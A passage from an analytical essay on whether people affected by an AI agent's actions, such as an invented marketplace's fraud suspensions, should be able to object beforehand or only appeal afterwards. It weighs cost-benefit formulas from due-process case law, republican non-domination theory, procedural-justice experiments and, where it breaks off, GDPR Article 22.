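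That reasoning was fair for an agency that had already asked Eldridge for his evidence, but it would be much less fair for the marketplace, which had asked the lens seller for nothing. If an operator finds that most successful appeals depend on facts its agent never had, it has a good reason to ask for those facts earlier.

### Turning the factors into a rule

The Supreme Court named the factors without explaining how to combine them. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, explained how in *Sutton v. City of Milwaukee* (Posner, 1982), a case about towing illegally parked cars. Under his approach, a court compares a safeguard's cost with its benefit. The benefit is the value of what a person might lose, multiplied by the probability that, without the safeguard, an error would make them lose it. Posner conceded that "quantification will rarely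 be possible", but thought that writing the relationship down mathematically could still help people think.

For an agent's action, five quantities are enough:

- $p$ is the chance that the action is wrongful.
- $r$ is the share of wrongful actions that a prior objection would catch.
- $L$ is the average loss when a wrongful action is left to a later appeal.
- $D$ is the cost of delaying an action that was correct.
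- $c$ is the cost of giving notice and hearing the objection, averaged over all actions.

With a later appeal alone, the expected loss per action is $p \times L$. If the operator adds a prior objection, some errors still get through, every correct action is late, and someone has to run the process. The expected loss is then

$$p(1-r)L + (1-p)D + c$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the condition under which the prior objection is worth having:

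$$p \times r \times L > (1-p) \times D + c$$

$L$ corresponds to the private interest in *Mathews*, $p$ and $r$ to the risk of error and the value of the safeguard, and $D$ and $c$ to the government's interest. The formula is stricter than the Court's approach, because Powell wrote that financial cost alone was not controlling and did not add up the factors.

In *Sutton*, $D$ was very large. Milwaukee towed illegally parked cars without warning, and the owners wanted notice and a hearing first. But the driver would have moved the car long before any hearing, so requiring notice would have meant giving up towing. $L$ was the use of a car for a few hours, and police officers seldom misjudge whether a car is illegally parked. Posner held that a prompt hearing after the tow was enough. Abandoned cars stay put while the city looks for their owners, and Milwaukee dropped its appeal on those because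 it decided that notifying owners before towing would not be difficult.

### A worked example with invented figures

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the marketplace's agent proposes 10,000 suspensions a month, of which 4%, or 400, are wrongful. Each wrongly suspended seller loses €150 a day, which nobody repays. Of these sellers, 30% appeal and get their accounts back after 12 days. The rest don't appeal and return after 60 days, when the suspension lapses.

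With a later appeal alone, the loss is:

- 120 sellers × 12 days × €150 = €216,000
- 280 sellers × 60 days × €150 = €2,520,000

That makes €2,736,000 a month, or an average loss $L$ of €6,840 per wrongly suspended seller.

Now suppose the company sends a notice and holds each suspension for two days. This catches 70% of the errors and costs €6 a case. Each real fraudster costs buyers and the company €40 for every day that he keeps trading. The total becomes:

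- 120 errors that still get through × €6,840 = €820,800
- 9,600 correct suspensions × 2 days × €40 = €768,000
- 10,000 cases × €6 = €60,000

The new total is €1,648,800, so letting sellers object beforehand saves €1,087,200 a month. For each proposed suspension, the company avoids about €192 in losses to innocent sellers and takes on about €83 in fraud and administrative costs.

The answer depends heavily on the cost of fraud. The notices save innocent sellers €1,915,200 and cost €60,000 to run, for a net saving of €1,855,200. They also allow 19,200 extra days of fraud, so they break even if a fraudster costs about €97 per day. If the daily cost is higher, the appeal alone is cheaper.

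The other inputs can reverse the result too. Each row of this table changes only what it names.

| Change | Appeal alone | With prior objection | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €2,736,000 | €1,648,800 | Prior objection |
| Window catches 50% of errors | €2,736,000 | €2,196,000 | Prior objection |
| Window catches 30% of errors | €2,736,000 | €2,743,200 | Appeal, barely |
| Only 1% of suspensions are wrongful | €684,000 | €1,057,200 | Appeal |
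| Appeals take 1 day, but still only 30% appeal | €2,538,000 | €1,589,400 | Prior objection |
| Everyone wrongly suspended appeals, and returns after 12 days | €720,000 | €1,044,000 | Appeal |

The last two rows are probably the most useful to an operator. Speeding up appeals from twelve days to one hardly changes the total loss, because 92% of it falls on sellers who never appeal. Getting every wrongly suspended seller to appeal would cut the loss by almost three quarters, even if appeals still took twelve days. A company that wants to rely on later appeals should first find out who isn't appealing.

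The formula multiplies $r$ by the average loss, which assumes that the sellers who answer a notice are typical of those the agent wrongly acts against. They may well be the same people who would have appealed anyway. If the window catches exactly the 30% who would have appealed, each of whom would have lost €1,800, the notices save €216,000 instead of the €820,800 the formula gives, while fraud and administration cost €828,000. A prior objection helps most when it reaches people who would never file an appeal. Answering an email that asks "did you change your bank details?" seems easier than starting a formal appeal, but an operator should check that with its own sellers.

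The formula also omits fraudsters who lie convincingly in their objections. If one fraudster in twenty avoided suspension this way and continued for another 60 days at €40 a day each, the extra loss would be €1,152,000 a month, which is more than the whole saving. The person or program that hears objections therefore has to be able to reject false ones. An objection window that clears everyone who replies could easily be worse than having no window.

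### Are the figures only guesses?

One objection to this arithmetic is that nobody knows the numbers. Posner's own attempt, in *Van Harken v. City of Chicago* (1997), shows how serious the problem can be. Drivers argued that the police officer who wrote a parking ticket should have to attend the hearing. The city issued 4 million tickets a year, and drivers contested about 67,000 of them in person. Posner supposed that the number of hearings would double if officers had to attend, that officers would turn up at half of them, and that each appearance would take two hours. This came to 134,000 police hours a year, the work of 67 full-time officers.

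To estimate the benefit, he assumed that 5% of decisions against drivers were wrong and that an officer's presence would halve that rate. With an average fine of $55, the safeguard was worth $55 × 0.025, or about $1.38, to each driver.

Posner assumed nearly all the inputs after the count of hearings, and he called the calculations "inexact, to say the least". He also compared a total for the city with a benefit for one driver. Correcting that comparison doesn't change his conclusion. A benefit of $1.38 per hearing comes to about $184,000 over 134,000 hearings, so the safeguard would be worth its cost only if an hour of police time cost less than $1.38. His conclusion would hold even if the guesses were wrong by a factor of ten.

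An operator can use its own guesses in the same way, by asking how wrong they would have to be to change the decision. In the marketplace example, allowing objections beforehand is worthwhile as long as more than about 1.8% of suspensions are wrongful. The company doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 4% or 6%, but it does need a way to rule out 1%. Reversal rates alone won't do that, as *Mathews* showed. The company can measure $c$ directly and estimate $D$ from past fraud losses. For $r$, it could delay a random sample of suspensions for two days and see what sellers say.

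Redish and Marshall (1986), in *Adjudicatory Independence and the Values of Procedural Due Process*, make a stronger version of the objection. They argue that the errors in such a sum tend to count against the procedure, because its administrative cost is certain and easy to see, whereas its benefit lies in preventing mistakes that might not have happened anyway. A court that balances the two will therefore generally side with the government. The same bias seems likely inside a company, where the fraud team reports its losses every week and nobody reports the sales that wrongly suspended sellers lose. The company could partly correct for this by making someone outside the fraud team responsible for estimating $L$, and by treating a missing figure as unknown rather than zero.

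Good estimates of $p$ and $L$ are of little use if the people hearing objections apply the wrong rule themselves. Kubitschek describes how the Social Security Administration practised "nonacquiescence", refusing to apply appeals courts' rulings to anyone except the person who had sued. By her account, thousands of disabled people lost benefits as a result. A recipient who objected to an official bound by that policy would have failed, however early she objected. If an agent suspends sellers under a mistaken policy and the reviewers follow the same policy, $r$ is close to zero for those errors until the policy changes.

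### Who bears the loss

A total cost counts each euro equally, regardless of who loses it. Suppose a day of fraud costs €100, slightly above the level at which relying on the appeal alone becomes cheaper. The appeal alone then saves €64,800 a month overall, but it leaves 280 more innocent sellers suspended, and they lose an average of €6,840 each. The gain goes to the company and to buyers, who may otherwise have each lost only a little or received a refund.

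An operator can partly answer this objection by giving the losses different weights. If it counts each euro lost by a wrongly suspended seller as two, the break-even cost of fraud rises from €97 to about €196 a day. No calculation can show whether two is the right weight, but if the operator writes the weight down, other people can dispute it.

An operator may also count only its own costs. In this example, the company pays for the notices and bears some of the fraud losses, but it never compensates the sellers. To the company, the appeal looks almost free and the prior objection looks like an expense of up to €828,000 a month, so it would reject a prior objection at nearly any error rate. Anyone judging an operator's decision should check whose losses are included in $L$. If the company had to compensate wrongly suspended sellers, its own costs would be much closer to those in the full calculation.

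Averages can also hide who goes without a remedy. IRRPP's *The Cost of Erroneous Parking Tickets*, from a research institute at the University of Illinois Chicago, examined tickets in Chicago, where *Van Harken* arose. Drivers contested only 7% of the tickets officials had written under false pretenses. Nine of the ten community areas with the lowest appeal rates had a larger share of Latinx residents than the city as a whole. As many as 22% of the erroneous tickets also drew late penalties, so Posner's $55 would understate what some drivers lost.

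In *Van Harken*, a driver who lost at the hearing could go to court, but filing cost $200 and the largest possible fine was $100. Posner called this remedy illusory and gave the city no credit for it. For the same reason, an operator shouldn't assume a 12-day loss for sellers who would have to spend more on an appeal than they could recover.

Marcus and colleagues argue that American civil courts have this problem. Tenants and debtors usually have the formal right to notice, a hearing and an appeal, but millions of them can't make real use of it without a lawyer. Marcus and colleagues want judges to draw out the relevant facts themselves, and courts to monitor and improve their procedures. Both ideas come from Judge Henry Friendly and the law professor Jerry Mashaw in the 1970s. In the formula, these changes would raise $r$ for people who wouldn't manage it alone. A marketplace could do some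 of that by asking a seller two specific questions instead of inviting her to "submit a statement".

### Mashaw's objection

Mashaw criticized the *Mathews* test in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* (1976), published the same year the Court announced the test. He argued that the Court had concentrated on questions of technique when it should have asked which values due process protects. Those values might include accuracy and a person's dignity. Someone whom an official condemns without hearing from them first may feel wronged even if the official turns out to be right, and $p \times r \times L$ has no term for that.

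Better data would not answer this criticism. If the marketplace improved its agent until only one suspension in a thousand was wrongful, the two-day window would fail the formula's test by a wide margin. It would fail for the lens seller too, even though she would have just as much reason as before to say that the company called her a fraud without asking her.

Redish and Marshall observe that under the *Mathews* test, a person can have an undisputed right to due process and still have no right to any procedure if the costs are high enough. They would start from a minimum that balancing can't remove, with a decision by someone independent at its core, and allow flexibility only above that minimum.

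Mashaw has difficulty saying how much procedure dignity requires. Cass (1986), *Due Process in the Administrative State*, reviews Mashaw's 1985 book of the same name. The book describes the *Mathews* approach as "social cost accounting" and faults it for needing an enormous amount of information. It bases its own theory on respect for persons and the principle that the state should not subject anyone to the will of another. But the buyers whom a fraudster cheats also have a claim to respect. Mashaw ends up weighing such claims against each other, and Cass points out that there is no obvious way to set the weights.

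So dignity doesn't remove the need to compare, and it gives an operator less guidance than the formula about whether an objection window should last two hours or two days. But it is a reason not to use the formula as the only test. Even if the formula shows that the burden of asking people first would exceed the losses avoided, the operator may still owe them something beforehand.

### Cheaper hearings and faster agents

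Hearings were expensive in 1976, as Powell assumed, but AI may change that. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Social Security Administration, whose procedure Eldridge challenged, has since built AI tools into several levels of its decision making. Magesh, Martin and colleagues worked with the US Department of Labor and Colorado's labour department to develop and evaluate generative AI tools for benefits programmes. A program that reads a seller's reply, compares it with her records and drafts a decision could reduce $c$ considerably.

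Cheaper hearings would hardly matter in the marketplace example. Cutting the cost of a case from €6 to 60 cents saves €54,000 a month, about 3% of the total cost with a prior objection. Nearly all of the rest comes from fraud during the window and errors that objections miss. Cheaper hearings matter more where little is at stake. Suppose an agent removes product listings, 5% of them wrongly, and each wrongful removal costs the seller €100. If allowing objections would catch half of these errors, it is worth €2.50 per removal. An operator that followed the formula would not allow them at €6 a case but would at 30 cents, provided that leaving a bad listing up for an hour did little damage.

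Two things could offset the saving. A reviewing program built on the same model as the agent, with the same records, may repeat the agent's mistakes, and then $c$ falls along with $r$. AI also makes objections easier to write, including dishonest ones. Powell expected nearly everyone to ask for a hearing if it postponed the cut-off, and that looks even more likely when a fraudster's agent can send a polite, detailed reply within seconds.

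Speed can raise or lower $D$. If fraudsters also use agents, they can take more money per hour, and the notice itself may prompt them to empty an account. In the example, fraud at €400 a day would cost €7,680,000 over the two-day window, far more than the notices could save. But $D$ also depends on how long the window lasts. Replies may spend much of an ordinary two-day window waiting for someone to read them, and AI-assisted review could nearly eliminate that wait.

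If it cut the window to half a day and everything else stayed as in the original example, the fraud cost per correct suspension would fall from €80 to €20. The shorter window would be better than the two-day one as long as it still caught at least 49% of the errors, compared with 70% before. Whether it would depends mostly on how quickly sellers read their email, which software can't change. The lens seller, for example, might miss the email because she is driving to her new city that afternoon.

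These quantities will keep changing, so an operator that calculates the balance only once will eventually rely on an outdated result. *Adaptable Due Process* (Parkin, 2012) makes this argument about American welfare. Since *Goldberg*, agencies had begun to cut off benefits through automated decisions that recipients found hard to challenge, and legal help had become scarcer. Parkin concluded that such changes may require courts to weigh the *Mathews* factors again. A marketplace has the same reason to repeat its calculation when it replaces the model behind its agent, because the new model may make fewer mistakes or make mistakes that affect different sellers.

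## Reasons for a prior objection that do not depend on error rates

If a new model cut the marketplace's wrongful suspensions to one in a thousand, the cost formula would no longer support hearing sellers before suspending them. Two arguments for an objection window would remain. First, the company could still close any shop, so sellers might have only its good intentions to rely on. Second, people want a hearing before somebody acts against them, whether or not they are likely to win. These arguments don't depend on error rates, but they don't establish a general right to object beforehand.

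### Power that nobody uses

The argument about power comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that runs from Roman writers through Machiavelli to the American founders. Philip Pettit, who did most to revive it, holds that freedom means living without *domination*. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) quotes his 1996 definition, under which one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere, "with impunity and at will", in choices the other is in a position to make.

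For Pettit, a person is unfree if someone else has the capacity to interfere with them, even if that capacity is never used. The usual example is a slave whose master is kind and never gives an order. Pettit thinks this slave is unfree because he has to keep the master kind. If freedom were only the absence of interference, the slave would be free for as long as the kindness lasted. *Freedom and Political Form* (Axtmann, 2019) quotes a passage in which Pettit writes that such a person's choices depend on the other's will "remaining a goodwill".

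The marketplace leaves the lens seller alone in most months, but it can suspend her and so interfere with her choice to run a shop. It can do this *at will* if little constrains it, as when its terms allow suspension "at our discretion", and *with impunity* if it faces few consequences for a wrongful suspension. A more accurate model changes neither condition. An error rate of one in a thousand describes how the company has used its power so far, and the company could use it differently next month.

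Pettit counts an act as interference only if it is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen somebody's options. In Hamilton's example, a passenger who takes a seat on the Metro without knowing that it is another passenger's favourite does not interfere. A mistaken suspension counts as interference, because the company means to stop the seller trading and is only wrong about whether she deserves it. A coding agent that wipes a customer's files through a bug is closer to the passenger on the Metro. Republican theory therefore applies more readily to suspensions and refusals than to accidents, which can do just as much damage.

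Intentional interference is not always domination either. Pettit mentions an alcoholic who thanks a friend for locking the drinks cupboard. Suppose the marketplace offered a setting that freezes payouts whenever the bank details change, and the lens seller had switched it on to protect herself from thieves. The freeze after her house move would be just as inconvenient, but she would have chosen it and could switch it off.

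Pettit developed most of this for governments, not marketplaces. Barros (2023), in *O modelo de democracia contestatória de Philip Pettit*, explains that Pettit separates the abuse of public power (*imperium*) from domination among private parties (*dominium*), and that he relies mainly on the state to address the private kind by restraining the stronger party through law. So a republican might tell the lens seller to ask for a better law rather than a better email from the fraud team. A marketplace also has less power over her if she can leave for one of five good rivals than if it has all the lens buyers.

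### Authors and editors

A government constantly interferes with people through taxes, permits and prisons. Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, gives the people two roles in controlling the government. As *authors*, they act together, mostly by electing representatives who compete to find policies worth having. This is meant to keep good policies from being overlooked. As *editors*, they act individually or in groups to challenge decisions that lack a justification acceptable to the whole public. These challenges are meant to keep out bad policies that serve only a faction.

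The sellers on a marketplace author almost nothing. They don't elect the fraud team or vote on its budget, so whatever control they have is editorial. Pettit divides editorial control into three forms, using the editor of a newspaper as his model:

- *Virtual* control: the editor could have stopped an article and let it through, and so shares responsibility for it.
- *Inhibitory* control: the writer expects the editor's reaction and leaves the doubtful paragraph out.
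- *Interventional* control: the editor actually rejects the article or changes it.

A seller who wins her appeal exercises interventional control. Inhibitory control, which works through the threat of appeal, would probably protect far more sellers because nobody has to file anything, but it is also the form that an agent most easily weakens. An official who remembers an embarrassing reversal may hesitate over the next file, whereas an agent's behaviour changes only if the operator feeds the result back into its instructions, thresholds or training. The threat of appeals therefore has to influence the people who run the agent, which it does only if they hear about the appeals and lose something because of them.

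Virtual control also looks doubtful here. Pettit's editor shares responsibility for what he lets through because he has read it. Most wrongly suspended sellers in the invented example never appeal, and it would be odd to say they approved their suspensions by keeping quiet, especially if they didn't know how to complain.

The newspaper comparison also has an implication for timing that Pettit doesn't draw out. An editor reads an article after the writer has finished it but before the paper prints it, much as a seller might object while a suspension is pending. A later appeal is more like a printed correction. Yet most of the institutions Pettit lists that serve individuals are courts, tribunals and ombudsmen, which usually step in after a decision has taken effect. His picture of the citizen as an editor therefore supports prior objection better than his list of institutions does.

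### Between consultation and appeal

According to Axtmann, Pettit's means of contestation are procedural, consultative and appellate. The table's middle column gives some of Axtmann's examples for governments, and the last column gives rough equivalents for the marketplace.

| Kind | In government | At the marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Rule of law, separation of powers, independent auditors | A published fraud rule, and an outsider who checks a sample of suspensions |
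| Consultative | Public hearings, advisory bodies, published drafts | Asking sellers about a new fraud rule before adopting it |
| Appellate | Judicial review, tribunals, ombudsmen | Reviewing a suspension after the seller complains |

A later appeal belongs in the last row of the table, but a prior objection has no row of its own. It comes at the same stage as a consultation. However, consultation in Pettit's sense is about proposed laws and decrees, while an objection, like an appeal, concerns one person and the facts of her case.

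Still, Pettit's reason for consulting people early applies here too. In *Depoliticizing Democracy*, Pettit (2004) says that an "ex ante opportunity" to question proposals spares people some of the burden of appealing afterwards. A seller who can answer two questions by email before a suspension is spared a good deal more. But this argument makes the earlier chance helpful rather than required. In the 2002 paper, Pettit calls prior consultation "a variant means of securing ends" that people might otherwise pursue through protest and appeal. He also leaves the choice of institutions to evidence about what works, since "nothing is fixed a priori". His more recent list of standard devices, in a lecture handout (Pettit 2024), includes a citizenry "ready to protest against possible actions". Such protest can also come before a decision, but it doesn't give anyone a hearing.

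Pettit is stricter about equal access to appeals. Barros, drawing on Pettit's chapter *Democracy, Electoral and Contestatory* (2000), reports that everyone a decision affects must have the same chance to appeal against it. Suppose the marketplace phones its hundred largest sellers before suspending them, but writes to other sellers only after suspending them. This may be efficient, since large sellers have more to lose and more buyers to disappoint. But a republican would see it as a bad sign, because the sellers who get a call beforehand are those who could already make trouble for the company.

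### Whether non-domination requires a prior objection

The case for requiring a chance to object beforehand starts from losses that nobody can restore, such as the lens seller's good name with buyers who have read that she is under review for fraud. If she can do nothing until the messages have gone out, her only protection before then is the company's wish not to hurt innocent sellers. Even if that wish is sincere, she still depends on the company's goodwill, as a slave depends on the goodwill of a kind master.

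This argument keeps its force as the agent improves, but it supports prior objection less than it seems to, because republicans don't normally think that protection has to come before the act. The lens seller's neighbour is able to break her windows, and she would get no hearing beforehand. She still doesn't live at his mercy, because he knows that the police would come and that he would have to pay. Pettit's definition requires that the stronger party can interfere "with impunity", and a reliable penalty afterwards removes the impunity. An appeal that ends in a serious penalty might also remove an operator's impunity.

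How serious would it have to be? Let $L$ be the average loss from a wrongful suspension, $q$ the share of wrongful suspensions for which the company ends up paying, and $F$ the amount it pays each time. The company bears the whole loss on average only if

$$q \times F \geq L, \quad \text{that is,} \quad F \geq \frac{L}{q}$$

In the invented marketplace, the average loss was €6,840 and 30% of wrongly suspended sellers appealed, so the penalty would have to be at least €22,800 per successful appeal to match the harm. The sellers who won had lost only €1,800 each, so repaying them would cost the company an average of €540 per wrongful suspension, about 8% of the harm. An operator therefore can't show that it acts at its own risk by pointing to generous refunds.

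Penalties deter malice better than honest mistakes, because a neighbour knows whether he is throwing a stone, but a company's fraud team doesn't know which of the day's suspensions is wrong. A heavy penalty still gives the team a motive to find out, and the easiest way may be to ask the seller. A good enough appeal process could therefore lead the company to let sellers object beforehand, even if no one required it to.

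Some operators can escape penalties. Hamilton argues that national governments struggle to hold multinational technology companies to account, partly because the companies work across borders and partly because they change their products faster than regulators can follow. That may strengthen the case for prior objections, but if a company's own staff decide them, under a policy the company can withdraw at any time, the people affected still depend on its goodwill. Protecting people from domination depends at least as much on who decides an objection as on when they decide it. Pettit wants the courts and tribunals that hear challenges to be separate from the bodies whose decisions are challenged, because otherwise there is little hope of a genuine test.

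Another argument against a prior objection is that it would give power to the wrong people. If every affected person could stop an action by objecting, a thief could keep his account open, and his buyers would be dominated in his place. This argument succeeds against a veto, but a prior objection is a chance to persuade someone who can stop the action and may refuse to. (A hold of unlimited length would come close to a veto, so obstructive objections need a separate answer.) Even the Roman republic, which Pettit admires for its checks, gave the veto to the tribunes of the plebs and not to each plebeian.

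The affected people may also want opposite things. Buyers with money in a fraudulent shop would object to delaying its suspension, while the seller objects to the suspension itself. Non-domination gives both a claim that the company shouldn't decide however it pleases, but it doesn't entitle either to the outcome they want.

Another difficulty with basing a prior objection on non-domination is that an action can be checked beforehand without the affected person taking part. Police usually have to satisfy a judge before they search a house, and the householder has no part in that decision. A marketplace could likewise have an outside reviewer approve or refuse every proposed message to buyers. That would restrain the company before it acted, without warning a thief. But the reviewer would see only the company's file, which would still omit the house move and the faulty adapters, and the seller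 would still be unable to do anything for herself.

Together, these arguments support a requirement that the operator not be the only judge of whether to take an action that may cause an irreversible loss, unless later penalties are heavy and certain enough to deter the operator. A prior objection decided by someone independent meets this requirement, and an outside reviewer meets it less completely. Where the operator can reverse the loss, a quick appeal to someone outside its control seems to be enough.

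### Rules, automation and discretion

Frank Lovett, another republican theorist, treats power as arbitrary to the extent that it is not constrained by effective rules, procedures or goals that everyone concerned knows about (*A General Theory of Domination and Justice*, 2010). On this view, the company could stop dominating its sellers without hearing from any of them, if it published a rule and someone made sure the company followed it. The rule might say, for example, that new bank details and three refund requests within a week lead to a 48-hour suspension.

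Such a rule would help the lens seller. She could have read it and waited a week before changing her bank details. She wouldn't need to please anyone on the fraud team, or wonder whether a sharp reply to an analyst last year had counted against her. Axtmann quotes Pettit's related idea that people who lose out under a good system should be able to attribute their loss to "tough luck" and not to someone's ill will. Moving house in the same week as a bad batch of adapters would fit that description.

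But a public, predictable rule can still be bad. The company might announce that it will suspend every seller who gets one complaint, and then do so. Pettit asks for more than predictability, because he wants power to follow the interests and opinions of those who live under it. Axtmann also doubts that the appeal to luck is honest, since differences in power have a lot to do with who suffers the disadvantages. The seller who moves house is unlucky, but luck is no longer a good description if the rule mostly affects sellers who rent and move often.

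Lovett's view also has a practical problem when applied to agents. The marketplace's agent suspends an account "when the signs look strong enough", which leaves nearly everything to judgment. Even the rule about three refund requests requires someone to decide whether these are three complaints or one complaint sent three times. If the company alone settles such facts, the rule constrains it less than the published text suggests. A rule reduces what a seller might need to contest, but what remains is usually the question of what happened, which she knows most about.

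By contrast, *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) argues, in Hamilton's summary, that government by algorithm could reduce domination. On their account, an algorithm has no will, so it can't be a dominating agent. It also removes the need for officials to use discretion when they apply a law, and it isn't swayed by hunger, mood or pride, as a human judge may be.

The arguments about discretion and mood seem right for a program that applies a fixed formula, and the lens seller might well prefer such a program to an analyst in a bad mood. Those arguments are weaker for an agent built on a language model, which has to interpret messages and weigh signs that nobody has reduced to a formula. Two sellers who give the same explanation in different words may get different results. The operator has then moved the discretion into the software, where it may be harder to find. Although the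 algorithm has no will, the company that runs it does, and that company chose the agent, set its threshold and can change either at any time.

Sparks and Jayaram accept much of this. In their example of a bank that uses an algorithm to decide on loans, customers must be able to challenge the decisions, and citizens must have equal influence over the bank's officials. Otherwise the algorithm may "simply transmit the will of its creators". They conclude that automation could reduce domination under the right conditions.

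That makes Hamilton's reply milder than its title suggests. He argues that advertising and social media algorithms already dominate people, because companies can use them to shape what users do and think, and users cannot hold anyone responsible. One of his examples is a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that advertisements on the couple's other devices won't reveal the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has already changed his behaviour to suit the system. Hamilton thinks his argument complements Sparks and Jayaram's, since they describe the conditions under which automation would reduce domination and he describes cases where those conditions are missing.

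The ring is a fairly mild case, and it isn't obvious that a badly timed advertisement is meant to worsen anyone's choices. Suspensions fit the theory better. A seller who has heard that the agent reacts to logins from new cities may stop travelling to trade fairs, or keep an old bank account open for years, even though the agent has never acted against her shop. An objection window would help her only if she knew about it and believed that someone would consider her objection.

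She also has to understand enough to object. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that Pettit's kind of control requires people to be able to tell when an interference is arbitrary. Rost tests a hypothetical superintelligent authority against six requirements, including accountability, corrigibility and non-domination, and finds that it fails four of them structurally. Better institutions might repair two of those failures, but Rost thinks non-domination would need new theory, because people can't check an authority whose reasoning they can never follow.

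The marketplace's agent isn't an authority of that kind, and a competent analyst can probably reconstruct why it picked out the lens seller. The seller can't if all she gets is a message about "unusual activity". Pettit argues that people can contest a decision only if they can see what the authorities are doing and how they justify it. Without that information, she would have to guess what she was accused of, and objecting before the suspension would help her little more than appealing after it.

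### What people value about having a say

An outside reviewer who never spoke to the lens seller could restrain the company and still leave her feeling badly treated. Psychologists have studied this reaction for decades in research on *voice*, the chance to give one's views to the person who decides. Pettit relies on some of this research himself, citing work by Tom Tyler and colleagues which found that how content people are with a ruling tends to depend on how impartial they think the process was, not on how much they like the result.

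*Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990) reports the experiment that bears most directly on timing. The experimenter gave 179 undergraduates a task and set a goal for it. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some could give it afterwards, and some had no chance to give it. Students also received relevant information about the task, irrelevant information, or none, which made nine groups in all.

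Students rated how much control they felt they had on a five-point scale.

| When students could speak | Average perceived control |
|---|---|
| Before the goal was set | 3.26 |
| After the goal was set | 2.52 |
| Never | 1.68 |

The fairness ratings followed the same order, highest among students who spoke beforehand, lower among those who spoke afterwards, and lowest among those who never spoke. Relevant information also made the procedure seem fairer. Perceived control explained only part of the effect of voice on these ratings. The students apparently valued having a say partly because it might get them something and partly for another reason, perhaps that it treated them as people whose opinion counted.

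The table doesn't show that a prior objection is fairer than a later appeal, or even that it feels fairer. Only the students who spoke beforehand saw the goal come down, from 12 to 10, so their higher ratings may reflect the timing, the experimenter's concession, or both. Separating the two would have required another group that spoke first and got no reduction.

That missing group matters to an operator because most people who object to an accurate agent will lose. If the marketplace's new model is wrong once in a thousand suspensions, the company will still suspend nearly every seller who answers a notice. We can learn little from the students who spoke first about how people feel when their objection fails. Some may be glad to have been asked, while others may feel worse than if nobody had asked, because they took the trouble to explain and it made no difference.

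The comparison between speaking afterwards and never speaking is cleaner, because neither group saw the goal fall. The students who spoke afterwards still felt more in control and judged the procedure fairer. Speaking afterwards raised perceived control by 0.84 points, a little over half the 1.58-point gain from speaking beforehand. A genuine appeal, unlike speaking afterwards in this experiment, can change the result, so the comparison may well understate how much people would value one. This experiment suggests that people would value a later appeal even if an operator could offer nothing else.

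Setting a goal for a laboratory task also differs greatly from closing a shop. The students lost no income, and no one had accused them of anything. A student loses nothing when an experimenter asks for an opinion a few minutes late, but a seller who is heard nine days late has gone nine days without sales. If the experiment misleads about timing, it may do so by making a later hearing seem more acceptable than it is.

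Promises about when people can object also matter. Van den Bos, Vermunt and Wilke (1996), in *The Consistency Rule and the Voice Effect*, found that people's expectations about a procedure influence how fair they judge it to be. If an operator announces an objection window and then skips it for urgent cases, sellers may therefore react differently than if it had never promised one. The operator would do better to say beforehand which actions it will take without asking.

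### Appeals against algorithms

Experiments on automated decisions give less clear results. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, tested several forms of appeal against automated content moderation in a large online experiment. None of them made people rate the decisions as more fair, accountable or trustworthy, or feel more in control, than having no appeal. In their written responses, participants objected to the decision itself, but also to the purpose of moderating content, the use of automation, and the inconsistency of the whole system.

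Those complaints may help explain the result. It is hard to argue that a machine shouldn't be deciding on a form with the question "why was this decision wrong?" The lens seller might complain both about the decision on her adapters and about a machine making it, and a reviewer could accept everything she says about the adapters without answering her complaint about the machine. A prior objection confined to the same question would have the same limits.

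Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) got a more encouraging result in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They showed 267 participants a loan decision and varied whether the process included explanations, human oversight and a way to contest the outcome. A chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations improved people's view of the information they received. Human oversight had no detectable effect. Operators commonly reassure people that "a human is in the loop", but these participants seem to have cared more about whether they could contest the decision.

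The two studies differ in too many ways to support a simple conclusion. One concerned social media posts and the other loans, and people may distrust Facebook in a way that no appeal process can fix. An appeal apparently improves people's opinion of an automated decision in some cases and not in others, but neither study compared a hearing before the decision with an appeal afterwards. The study of students with the moving goal is more direct evidence on the effect of timing, although it is confounded.

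### Why feeling fairly treated is not enough

All of these experiments measured opinions, and a procedure can seem fair without being fair. The students who spoke too late to change anything still rated their treatment more highly than the silent students did. An operator might likewise make its sellers happier for a while by adding a comment box to every suspension notice and deleting the comments, but it would suspend exactly the same people.

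Republican theory explains what is wrong with that better than the psychology does. A slave with a kind master may say, and believe, that he is treated fairly. His answer is evidence of how the master treats him, but the master still has the same power over him. Similarly, a high fairness score can't show that anyone else controls a company's power to suspend.

The ratings can mislead in the other direction too. A thief who objects to his suspension and loses may rate the process as unfair, and a seller who wrongly escapes suspension will probably rate it highly, while the buyers he later cheats aren't surveyed. Perceived fairness can't replace accuracy or independent control, but it still matters to an operator, because people who think a procedure is a sham have little reason to use it, and an appeal that nobody uses doesn't correct errors or restrain anyone.

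Mashaw's criticism of the cost test rests on the claim that a person may be owed a hearing out of respect, whatever she would say on a questionnaire. This claim doesn't depend on the laboratory evidence, so the confound can't weaken it. By itself, it doesn't settle when she should be heard, because a later appeal also gives her a hearing. It favours asking first most clearly when the action itself accuses her to other people. The marketplace inconveniences the lens seller if it holds a payout for a day while asking about her new bank details, but if it tells her customers that she is under review for fraud before asking her, it has accused her without hearing her side, even if the review later finds her guilty.

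## What current law requires before and after an automated action

As of December 2026, laws on automated decisions rarely give someone like the lens seller a right to object before an action takes effect, even if the marketplace owes her a hearing out of respect. They are more likely to require a general notice that software makes decisions, a human review before the action, or a review afterwards. A person who reviews the case beforehand usually doesn't have to speak to her.

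### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds companies and public bodies that handle personal data in the European Union. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. Cancelling someone's contract has a legal effect. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention as examples of decisions that affect people to a similar degree.

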